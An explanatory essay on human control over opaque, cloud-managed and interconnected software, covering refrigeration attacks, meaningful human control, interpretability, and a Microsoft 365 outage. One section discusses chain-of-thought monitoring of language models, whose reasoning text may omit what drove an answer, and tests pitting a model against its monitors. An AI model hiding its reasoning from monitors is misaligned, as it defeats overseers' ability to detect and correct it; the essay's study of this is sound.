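# Human control over opaque, cloud-managed and software-dependent technology, and what technological optimism and pessimism mean for AI governance

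## What it means for people to control a technology

Power grids, hospitals, railways and food stores now rely on software for work that people once did with switches, valves and gauges. These are critical technologies, meaning that their failure or misuse would endanger lives or essential services, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of them. The operator, the person or organisation that uses the system to do a job, often cannot inspect the software. The provider, the company that supplied it, often still has access to it after the sale or runs it on its own servers. The system also usually needs several other systems to work. Many conclude that people are losing control of the technology they depend on.

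Whether that is right depends on what control is and whose control we mean. For example, a hospital can lose control of a scanner that the manufacturer still controls.

### Four conditions

Human control is the ability of an identified person or body to know what a system is doing, decide what it should do, make that decision take effect in time, and carry on if the system stops. Deciding requires authority, which is a right that may come from ownership, a contract or the law. Having the password does not by itself give someone that right. What counts as "in time" depends on how fast the harm arrives. A response within ten minutes is soon enough for a cold room but too late for a car that has to brake. Carrying on requires a fallback, which is a tested way to keep the essential function going without the system.

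*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a survey chapter, defines control in a largely similar way, as the capacity to make informed choices, within an adequate time, that influence the system. The definition doesn't include fallback, which is a serious gap for equipment that must keep running. A shopkeeper who can switch off a faulty cold room but has nowhere else to put the food has very little control over what happens to the food.

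### A cold room that runs from someone else's server

Suppose a food store has a cold room with an electronic controller that reads the temperature sensors and switches the compressor on and off. At set times, the controller also starts a defrost, stopping the cooling while a heater melts the ice on the coils. The temperature settings, defrost timetable and alarm limits are stored on the provider's server, where the provider's technicians can change them. El Patagónico's *Ciberataque a supermercados* describes similar real systems that monitor freezers and display cabinets remotely, raise an alarm when the temperature climbs, and schedule defrosting.

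Four parties might have some claim to control this room.

| | Knowledge | Authority | Timely effect | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop manager | Of what the controller displays | Over the food; over the settings if the contract allows | Through the provider, unless the room has a hand switch | If the store has prepared one |
| Provider | Of the machine, hardly of the food | As far as the contract goes | Yes, while server and connection work | None inside the store |
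| Regulator | Little, and late | Yes, by law | Slow, through other people | None of its own, but it can demand one |
| Intruder | Often good | None | Yes | Needs none |

The manager's position is weaker than it looks, because his readings come from the controller he is trying to check. Researchers at the security firm Claroty showed in August 2026 that a compromised refrigeration controller could stop cooling and display false temperatures at the same time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. A cheap thermometer on the shelf would let him know the temperature independently. Timely effect is harder to restore. If he has neither access to the settings nor a hand switch, his decision to cool the room takes effect only after he reaches somebody at the provider.

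Remote management can also alert a store manager to equipment failure. When intruders overheated refrigerators across France in October 2026, monitoring teams warned one manager in Normandy before he reached his shop, The Business Times reported in *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. An old thermostat would have failed without alerting him. But he could not act on the warning in time, and he arrived to find freezers at 40 degrees Celsius.

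On an ordinary day, the provider comes closest to full control. It sees the readings from every store it serves and can change a setting in seconds. But it does not know what is on the shelves or whether someone has propped the door open, and when its server fails it can do little except send a van. Attackers can also get in through the provider. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that one French retail group said the attack had affected a company that managed its refrigeration.

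A regulator can set standards, punish a store that ignores them and insist on a fallback, but it has little direct control over the refrigeration equipment. After the October attack, France's cybersecurity agency contacted the vendor and began looking for other companies to warn, according to *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, citing a source close to the prime minister. If the agency had to look for these companies, it probably had no ready list of who ran the equipment.

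The intruder may know more than the manager, since he can see the true temperatures behind the false ones, and his commands work at once, but he has no right to give them. He also needs no fallback, because he does not care whether the food keeps. He can spoil the stock just by changing a setting, whereas preserving it requires all four conditions every day. Hackers do "take control" of a system in one sense, but in such an attack the manager and the provider lose timely effect, and nobody with the authority to use it gains it.

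None of the four parties meets every condition alone, but the manager and the provider can meet them together if the contract is clear, the phone works and the store has somewhere else to put the food.

### Meaningful human control

These conditions describe what a person can do. Meaningful human control is a different standard, which concerns whether the right reasons determine what the system does and whether somebody is accountable for it. The term comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, introduced it.

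The UK government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Its Ministry of Defence had also written, in a 2011 doctrine note, that existing drones were only a small technical step from one that could fire based on its own sensors, and that such an attack would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 saw that both statements could be true if "control" meant very little. Somebody always sets a mission's parameters, but Article 36 considered that clearly insufficient on its own. For each individual attack, it demanded adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, a positive action by a human operator to begin the attack, and accountability for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells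 them to.

This list does not include fallback, which hardly matters for most weapons because an unfired missile usually leaves things as they were. Fallback matters more for a cold room, because its contents warm up when the cooling stops.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the fullest philosophical account of such control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of that mechanism and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

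Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Good results are not enough, because the system would also have to behave correctly if the facts were different. The clearest example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. It sorted new photographs correctly when they followed the same pattern, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Until such a picture appeared, its users had no sign that it was responding to the background instead of the animal.

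Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. This requirement can fail even when everyone is competent in their own way and means well. In one of their cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but think that responsibility for its use belongs only to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training, so no one meets both parts of the requirement. The same could easily happen in a food store if a technician at the provider knows that the controller is unreliable while the manager, who must answer for the food, believes that it is sound.

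Neither condition requires the responsible person to be nearby. Some scholars insist that a human must start each attack close to the moment it happens, while others think a commander who has followed a proper targeting procedure beforehand may leave the engagement to the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group in principle, but doubt that commanders currently understand the machines well enough for this to work. On this account, people can still have meaningful control over a cold room whose settings are held in another town.

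The account is less helpful about whose reasons count. Its definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, and it allows that a system may be under meaningful human control while serving a bad end. One of its examples is a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants, she understands it, and she is to blame. By the same logic, a hijacked cold room tracks the intruder's reasons and traces back to him. It seems right to exclude an intruder's reasons as not relevant, but doing so requires a prior judgement about who is entitled to decide, which is again the condition of authority.

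### A term without an agreed meaning

Critics object that nobody agrees on what "meaningful human control" means. Liu and Xu, who favour the idea, concede that it has no universally accepted definition and that this hinders its use in policy or legislation. It is even unclear what is to be controlled. Article 36 wrote of individual attacks, but *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that others dropped the qualifier, and the phrase may now refer to a whole weapon system, its critical functions or one attack. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) finds an ambiguity in the tracking-and-tracing framework too, although he considers its purpose, preventing situations in which no moral agent is responsible, clear enough.

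Diplomats have not settled the matter. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group finished three years of work on autonomous weapons with a report that affirms the need for human control and judgement. The group also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has reason to be disappointed, but the deletions matter because anyone checking whether control exists would rely on those properties.

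Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons also disputed word order. *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a participant's account in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, reports that "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment", a change the United States supported. Egypt objected that a state could then claim to comply by fitting a safety device to the machine, but the new order stayed. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. In November the states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

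The objection is valid but limited. The disagreements are mostly about when a person must act, how directly, and over what, and a lawyer who needs a threshold will not find one in the philosophy. But even when a human is formally in charge throughout, the tracking and tracing conditions rule out cases where an operator approves whatever the screen proposes without being able to judge it, where a system gives right answers for a reason nobody would endorse, or where one person in an organisation understands the machine and someone else takes the blame.

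### The argument that control is weakening

The worry about modern software can now take the form of an argument:

1. Software systems grow opaque: those who need to know how a system produces its behaviour do not know it, or cannot.
2. Software systems grow interconnected, in places so tightly that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.
3. Providers manage these systems remotely, from servers that the operators do not own.
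4. People lose the skill and the means to do without them.
5. Therefore human control weakens.

Each premise affects the four conditions. Opacity and interconnection both reduce people's knowledge of the technology, and interconnection also shortens the time for a decision to take effect. Remote management gives others the power to act and sometimes the right to decide. The loss of skill and equipment removes the fallback.

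The conclusion could mean that control has been lost altogether, so that nobody now meets a condition somebody used to meet, or that it has passed from one party to another, as when a store hands its temperature settings to a provider. Remote management by itself supports only the second reading, because someone is still operating the technology from elsewhere. Opacity can support either reading. A company that keeps its code secret still knows how the code works, but if even the engineers who built a system cannot explain its behaviour, nobody has that knowledge. Lost skill can also support either reading, since contractors may still have the skill or it may have died out.

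A claim that control has been transferred needs different evidence from a claim that it has been lost, and the remedies differ too. To show a transfer, it is enough to identify the party that gained control, whereas showing a loss means checking everyone who might have kept control and finding that none of them did. An operator can regain transferred control, at least in part, through a better contract, a right of access or a law. If control was lost because nobody understands the system, a contract can't restore it, and the remedy has to be research, a simpler design or a decision not to use the system.

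The claim that control has weakened also assumes, without saying so, that nothing has made up for what people gave up. The Normandy manager's early warning is a small counterexample. Any such claim needs a baseline, and people had limited control over a shop with a mechanical thermostat at three in the morning, when nobody was awake to check it.

Finally, the premises describe a trend, and people disagree about whether anyone could have steered it differently. On the tool view, or instrumentalism, technology is a neutral means whose effects depend on its users. On the autonomous-force view, technology develops by its own logic and shapes society largely regardless of what people choose. Technological optimism is the judgement that technology does or will bring more good than bad, and technological pessimism is the judgement that the bad does or will outweigh the good.

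A person can be pessimistic about technology and still think people can control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* dates the turn away from an earlier, hopeful view of technology to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people banned machines because they feared that improved ones would one day replace humankind.

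## Opacity: controlling what one cannot inspect

The argument that control is weakening begins with the claim that software is becoming more opaque. Opacity depends on the person, since a controller that baffles a shop manager may be perfectly clear to the engineer who programmed it. Anyone making a claim about opacity or control therefore has to specify whom it concerns.

### Opaque to whom, and when

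In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque relative to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its result. A cold-room controller can thus be opaque to a new technician until she has read the documentation. Which elements matter depends on the kind of process, and people may disagree about them. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

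Humphreys also defined a stronger case, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone because their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. He was thinking of computer simulations, which run through so many steps so quickly that no person or group could reproduce them in practice. Mathematicians can divide a long proof among themselves so that somebody checks each part, but no group has checked every step of a large simulation.

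Even essential opacity need not be permanent, because people can sometimes replace a process they can't understand. Humphreys accepted that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now have to approximate.

Others doubt that human limits are the main cause. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers who neglect good software engineering. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, in machine learning as well as in simulations, does not arise from human limits. The dispute has practical consequences because better engineering can fix badly written code but cannot remove the limits of the human mind.

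### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* traces opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the way machine learning works at scale. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay that discusses her paper, concludes from it that policy should consider the source of the opacity, because a remedy for one source does nothing for another.

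Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to remedy, at least technically. A refrigeration company may refuse to tell a store how its controller decides when to defrost, to keep the information from competitors. But someone at the company knows, so a contract or disclosure law can require the company to disclose it, or the company can share it with an auditor who promises confidentiality.

Even if the company hands over its code, the store manager can't read it. He needs training or an adviser who does not work for the provider. Training is only a partial solution, because few people master both their own field and the software they use in it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a military commander who knows a great deal about war but very little about the system she has to deploy.

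With machine learning at scale, neither disclosure nor expertise is enough. Suppose a hospital uses a system that learned to recognise an eye disease from a very large collection of scans. Its developers can inspect every number in the model and still be unable to say why it classified one patient's eye as diseased. A law that forced them to publish the model would end the secrecy, but the hospital would receive a huge file of numbers that nobody can interpret. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The remedies here are research into how such models work, a simpler model, or a narrower use.

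### What the operator loses

Opacity reduces control by making a system hard to predict. An operator who does not know how a system works can only extrapolate from what it has done before, which is a poor guide to what it will do in a new situation.

A manager who can't inspect a system has trouble telling a fault from normal behaviour. If the temperature in a cold room rises at two in the morning, the compressor may have failed or the controller may have started a defrost, and a manager who doesn't know the defrost schedule can't tell which. A hidden defect can also pass for normal operation until something triggers it.

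Even an operator who knows that something is wrong may choose the wrong correction. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals, but ranked patients with asthma as safer than other patients. It did so because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. Someone who saw only the odd result might have blamed bad data and collected more, which would have reproduced the pattern. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could find the weight given to asthma and change it.

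These losses matter more when the system acts by itself. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose opaque recognition system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the system only advises, a guard can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon attacks the person, perhaps out of range of anyone who could call it off. Opacity also makes such attacks harder to prevent, because operators who do not know what confuses the system cannot tell which situations to keep it out of.

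The case is hypothetical, and Wood and Rebera compare the combination of autonomy and opacity only with opacity alone. The cold room is an example of autonomy alone. Its defrost timer runs without anyone's approval, but this does little harm because the manager can learn its rule and schedule his deliveries around it. A system that is both autonomous and opaque leaves the operator with little protection, because autonomy removes the chance to catch an error as it happens and opacity removes much of the chance to rule it out beforehand.

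### Why a network is opaque to its makers

A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. At the start, the weights are random and the output is useless. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After very many such steps, the network may recognise a disease or write a letter.

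The makers wrote the training program, but they did not write the rules that the finished network follows. The pneumonia model contained no line of code that lowered the risk estimate for patients with asthma. Whatever it had learned about asthma was spread across many weights, each of which might also affect how it handled age or blood pressure. *The Story So Far*, an essay on research into such networks, describes language models as "grown, not built" and explains that whoever runs one can see every unit and which units respond, but still not know how the whole model works.

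Nothing in training favours a neural network that people can understand. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made this point in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He compared training with evolution, which also produces complicated things without any pressure to make them understandable. Biologists have still learned a great deal about living bodies, and Nanda concludes that neural networks are "only kind of a black box".

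### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network cause which behaviour. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected units that together do a recognisable job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that such explanations be causal and falsifiable. Roughly, if a researcher claims that a circuit detects snow, disabling it should change how the network responds to snowy pictures, and if nothing changes, the claim is wrong.

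Researchers disagree about how fully people can understand neural networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding and reports progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, though it acknowledges that some in the field have turned to more pragmatic aims. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp, because so short an explanation would leave out most of what the model does. The sceptics also point out that people cannot spell out how they make their own decisions.

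*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability research has already proved useful. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better classifier. This is evidence that interpretability helps engineers build models, but helping an operator control one is a different task.

However, control may not require a complete explanation. If a hospital wants to know whether its model treats asthma as protective, a method that explains only part of the model may be enough. Such methods are much weaker for finding out whether the model contains anything dangerous at all, since the danger may lie in the part that nobody has explained. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that better interpretability could help people set bounds on a system's possible errors. An operator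 would want that kind of assurance, but he presents it as a hope for the research, not something it can already provide.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer or act. A person or another program can read this text, called a chain of thought, without deciphering the model's weights, and may notice that the model is pursuing the wrong goal before it acts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce unwanted behaviour. But the text is part of the model's output, not a record of its calculations, so it can leave out what determined the answer. Gizmodo also notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

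In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI deliberately set the model against its monitors, so it does not show that Astra conceals its reasoning in everyday use. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

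Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their internal results through the same layers several times, so that more of the work can take place without appearing as text. Some outside experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that competitors would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

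If it comes to that, control will have been lost and not transferred, because no other party gains the understanding that the provider loses.

### Can testing replace explanation?

Liu and Xu hold that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system makes its decisions. Some medical ethicists disagree, because medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though how it works remains uncertain. They still have a good deal of control over these treatments, because they know from trials and experience what the drugs do, they choose the dose, and they can stop the treatment.

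The ethicists add that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other operations for breast cancer, because they had a plausible theory that it made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A large trial of beta-carotene, which people expected to protect against lung cancer, ended early because more of those who took it got the disease and more of them died. Doctors' judgements are often opaque too, since an experienced physician may be unable to say what made her suspect an illness. The ethicists argue that a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because nobody can explain its results will miss diseases it could have found. They think the hospital should instead test each system on a specific task and permit it only for that task.

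Other ethicists reply that accuracy in a test does not by itself benefit patients, because a doctor still has to interpret the result and the patient has to accept it. A somewhat less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health. This is plausible, but a trial could settle it by comparing patients' outcomes under each system.

Testing substitutes for explanation as long as the conditions of use resemble those of the test. For a drug they often do, because the lithium a pharmacy sells this year is the same substance researchers tested years ago. But a provider can replace a software model overnight, and the old test results then describe a model that is no longer in use. Using a system can also change the conditions. The pneumonia model predicted deaths accurately under the care hospitals were then giving, but its accuracy for asthma patients would have fallen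 sharply if hospitals had started to act on its predictions.

Rare failures are a separate difficulty because the number of tests needed grows as the acceptable risk shrinks. If a system fails with probability p on each occasion, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Three thousand clean tests are therefore enough for 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million clean tests, all under realistic conditions. One failure in a thousand may be tolerable in a system that sorts routine scans, with a doctor checking the doubtful ones, but not in one that can black out a region, and nobody can run three million realistic trials on a power grid. Amodei, who has an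 interest in the conclusion because he runs a company that invests in interpretability, makes the same point about high-stakes uses of AI, where a small number of mistakes could be very harmful.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. Someone who trusts tests over explanations can reasonably call this an improvement, even though Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. But if the flags depended partly on reading that reasoning, fewer flags could also mean that the monitors noticed less.

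Wood and Rebera advise operators to avoid opaque systems by default and use one only when it clearly improves matters, with stricter limits on time and place the less they understand it. Operators should also get to know the system through practice, as a handler gets to know an animal, until they recognise the signs that it is near the limit of its abilities. This familiarity is useful, but it can turn into the excessive trust that makes reviewers careless, and a software update may make it worthless.

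Limits of this kind keep the conditions of use close to those of the test, but someone has to know which conditions matter. The developers of the classifier that used snow to identify wolves could have tested it on thousands of photographs and restricted its use to the same breeds, cameras and times of day. They would have had no reason to restrict the weather as well unless they knew that the classifier relied on snow.

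## Complexity and interconnection: how small faults become large failures

Software can fail badly even when its makers have full access to it. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service broke down around the world for almost a day, although Microsoft had written the code and ran the servers. Concern about failures like this one is behind the second premise of the argument that control is weakening, which is that systems are becoming more interconnected.

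### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators took a lamp in the control room to mean that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

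Perrow blamed two properties of the plant more than the people in it. One was interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. The other was tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little spare time or stock and no other way to do the job.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if it loses its timetable the students can wait a week. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that its engineers know fairly well what will happen if a gate jams. A nuclear plant is complex, so several small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and it is also tightly coupled, so the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is going on. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is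 built, not because they are common. In his theory, better parts and staff make them rarer but cannot rule them out.

He also thought the two properties require opposite kinds of management. People facing a strange combination of faults need freedom to investigate and improvise, but in a tightly coupled process everyone must carry out fixed instructions immediately.

Adding safety devices, the obvious remedy, also adds parts that can break or interact with the rest of the system. The designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966, a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safety devices can also lead people to take more risk, as when captains with radar sail faster through fog.

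Perrow argues that a new safeguard adds interactions, and that its designers can't list all of them beforehand. This is not a case against safeguards in general, since taking out a reactor's emergency cooling wouldn't make it safer.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini replied in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that some organisations already did what Perrow considered impossible. Their research group had studied American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets a minute or so apart on a crowded deck. On quiet days these organisations followed the ordinary chain of command. When the work became intense, whoever had the relevant skill made the decisions, whatever their rank, and staff had rehearsed a separate set of roles for emergencies. They also trained constantly, kept spare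 staff and equipment, and encouraged each other to report mistakes.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls in the records, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support the high-reliability school. Some of the close calls involved safeguards. The air force kept an armed bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station fell silent, the crew could report whether it was under attack or had a technical fault. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice a few miles away. Sagan argued that if it had hit the station and its bombs had exploded, commanders would have seen much the same signs as in a Soviet attack. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

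But a close call can support either theory. Perrow's followers attribute it to luck, while the high-reliability school credits the organisation with catching its error in time. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since a long safe record may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. The high-reliability research, in turn, began by choosing organisations that had done well, so it may have missed others that had the same habits and failed.

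Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both schools confuse safety with reliability. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Nothing had broken, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

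Leveson's group thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he focused mainly on adding spare equipment, when engineers can also simplify a design or make its parts less dependent on each other. They thought the high-reliability school was too optimistic because the organisations it studied ran systems that engineers had already made manageable. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a delay in one sector need not cause a collision in the next. Leveson proposed treating safety as a problem of control, in which engineers work out which limits on a system's behaviour prevent harm and then make sure that someone or something enforces each limit.

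### How Microsoft 365 failed

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 to 13 November 2026 involved a hidden defect and several protective measures. In its final post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a defect in its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as Exchange Online, the company's email system. Reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) and the North American daily peak together triggered the defect. Microsoft said the servers would have coped with all three at once if the defect had not been there.

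The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had written specially for these servers and began installing in July 2026. The fix caused lock contention, in which many tasks queue for the same resource and work stalls while they wait (iTnews, *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*). Under enough load, the queue used up a server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding.

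Microsoft introduced the change gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the company had tested it under load, but with different traffic and on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, so the tests did not cover the conditions in which the defect had the greatest effect.

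At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and an automatic system moved Teams traffic to a second gateway that Exchange Online also used. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a new version of its software. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published an early summary on 16 November, had attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report describes it as planned maintenance.

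For about 15 hours nothing seemed wrong. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak, and at 16:20 UTC the main incident began. As servers froze, the traffic system redirected their users to working servers, increasing the load until those froze too. When North America ran out of capacity, the system sent traffic to other regions and the overload spread there.

According to Lamanna's summary, more than 80 per cent of servers became unresponsive in less than two hours. ITPro and iTnews took this figure to cover the whole gateway, while El Cronista (2026) and IBTimes UK, both drawing on the later final report, apply it only to North America. The final report is more reliable, but on either reading most of the system's busiest region stopped working.

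Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units, partly to stop a fault in one from reaching the others. This division did not contain the failure "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. The outage therefore required two hidden faults, one that froze the servers and another that let the failure spread.

Microsoft's engineers first thought that demand had surged. They didn't determine until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the incident, that the real problem was missing servers. They then suspected the component that checks whether servers are healthy, because servers were failing its tests and withdrawing from service. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a gradual recovery that evening and admitted a couple of hours later that the restored servers could freeze again. Engineers exchanged more than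 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and an internal memo described the response as a "fog of war".

This failure fits Perrow's theory well in one respect, because an unexpected combination of events spread faster than skilled people could understand it. But engineers have long known that redirecting traffic can overload the servers that receive it, so they could have limited the damage from this kind of failure even though they could not have predicted the exact sequence of events.

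### The arithmetic of an overload

Conditions that are harmless separately can bring down a system together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 servers share 6,000 units of load equally. Each is designed to carry 100 units, but a hidden defect freezes any server that carries more than 80.

| Situation | Total load | Working servers | Load on each | Result with the defect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
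| Ordinary day | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | All run |
| 14 servers out | 6,000 | 86 | 69.8 | All run |
| 15 per cent more load | 6,900 | 100 | 69 | All run |
| Both together | 6,900 | 86 | 80.2 | Servers begin to freeze |

When the first server freezes, the other 85 carry 81.2 units each. After ten freeze, the remaining 76 carry 90.8 each. Every loss makes the next more likely, so the automatic redirection that normally protects users spreads the failure.

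Without the defect, all 86 servers would keep running at 80.2 units, and the system could lose another 17 before any server passed its limit. One more working server would have lowered the load to 79.3, and turning away 1 per cent of requests would have lowered it to 79.4. Either would have prevented the collapse. An engineer could easily have done either in time, but one who didn't know about the defect would have thought there was plenty of room and seen no reason to act.

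The outcome changes if the same servers are partitioned. Suppose they form four separate groups of 25, each with a quarter of the load, and the 14 missing servers leave two groups with 21 working servers and two with 22. Each server in the smaller groups has to carry 82.1 units, so both of those groups fail, while the larger groups survive because each server carries only 78.4. Half the users keep their service, whereas all of them lose it in the shared pool.

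If the load rises by only 14 per cent, however, each server in the shared pool carries 79.5 units and everything keeps running, while the two smaller groups still fail, at 81.4 units per server. Sharing the load therefore prevents some small failures but makes the rare large one worse. Engineers may reasonably choose different designs depending on whether they want fewer incidents or no catastrophe.

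### Recovery and repair

The same arithmetic explains why recovery was slow. If 20 servers in the example come back while 6,900 units of load are still waiting, each receives 345 units and freezes at once. Until more servers are ready, the engineers can safely admit only 1,600 units, less than a quarter of the traffic. Waiting traffic also overloaded the servers as they returned in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

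Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. They did this in large blocks, sometimes more than half of a region's servers at a time. The main disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Twelve hours later, Microsoft declared the incident over.

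The ability to switch gateways helped cause the outage when Teams traffic moved onto the affected gateway, but it later let Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recover sooner than email by moving to another one. Judging this safeguard by only one of these events might have led Microsoft to remove it or leave it unchanged. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), the company instead plans to change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, divide the gateway's capacity and shrink the zones that can fail together.

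Its other plans include load shedding, which refuses some requests to protect the rest, and AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the system's health. Load shedding enforces a limit on behaviour, as Leveson recommends. The agents may shorten the hours of confusion, but they also add to an already complicated system, and engineers will need a way to notice when the agents' diagnosis is wrong.

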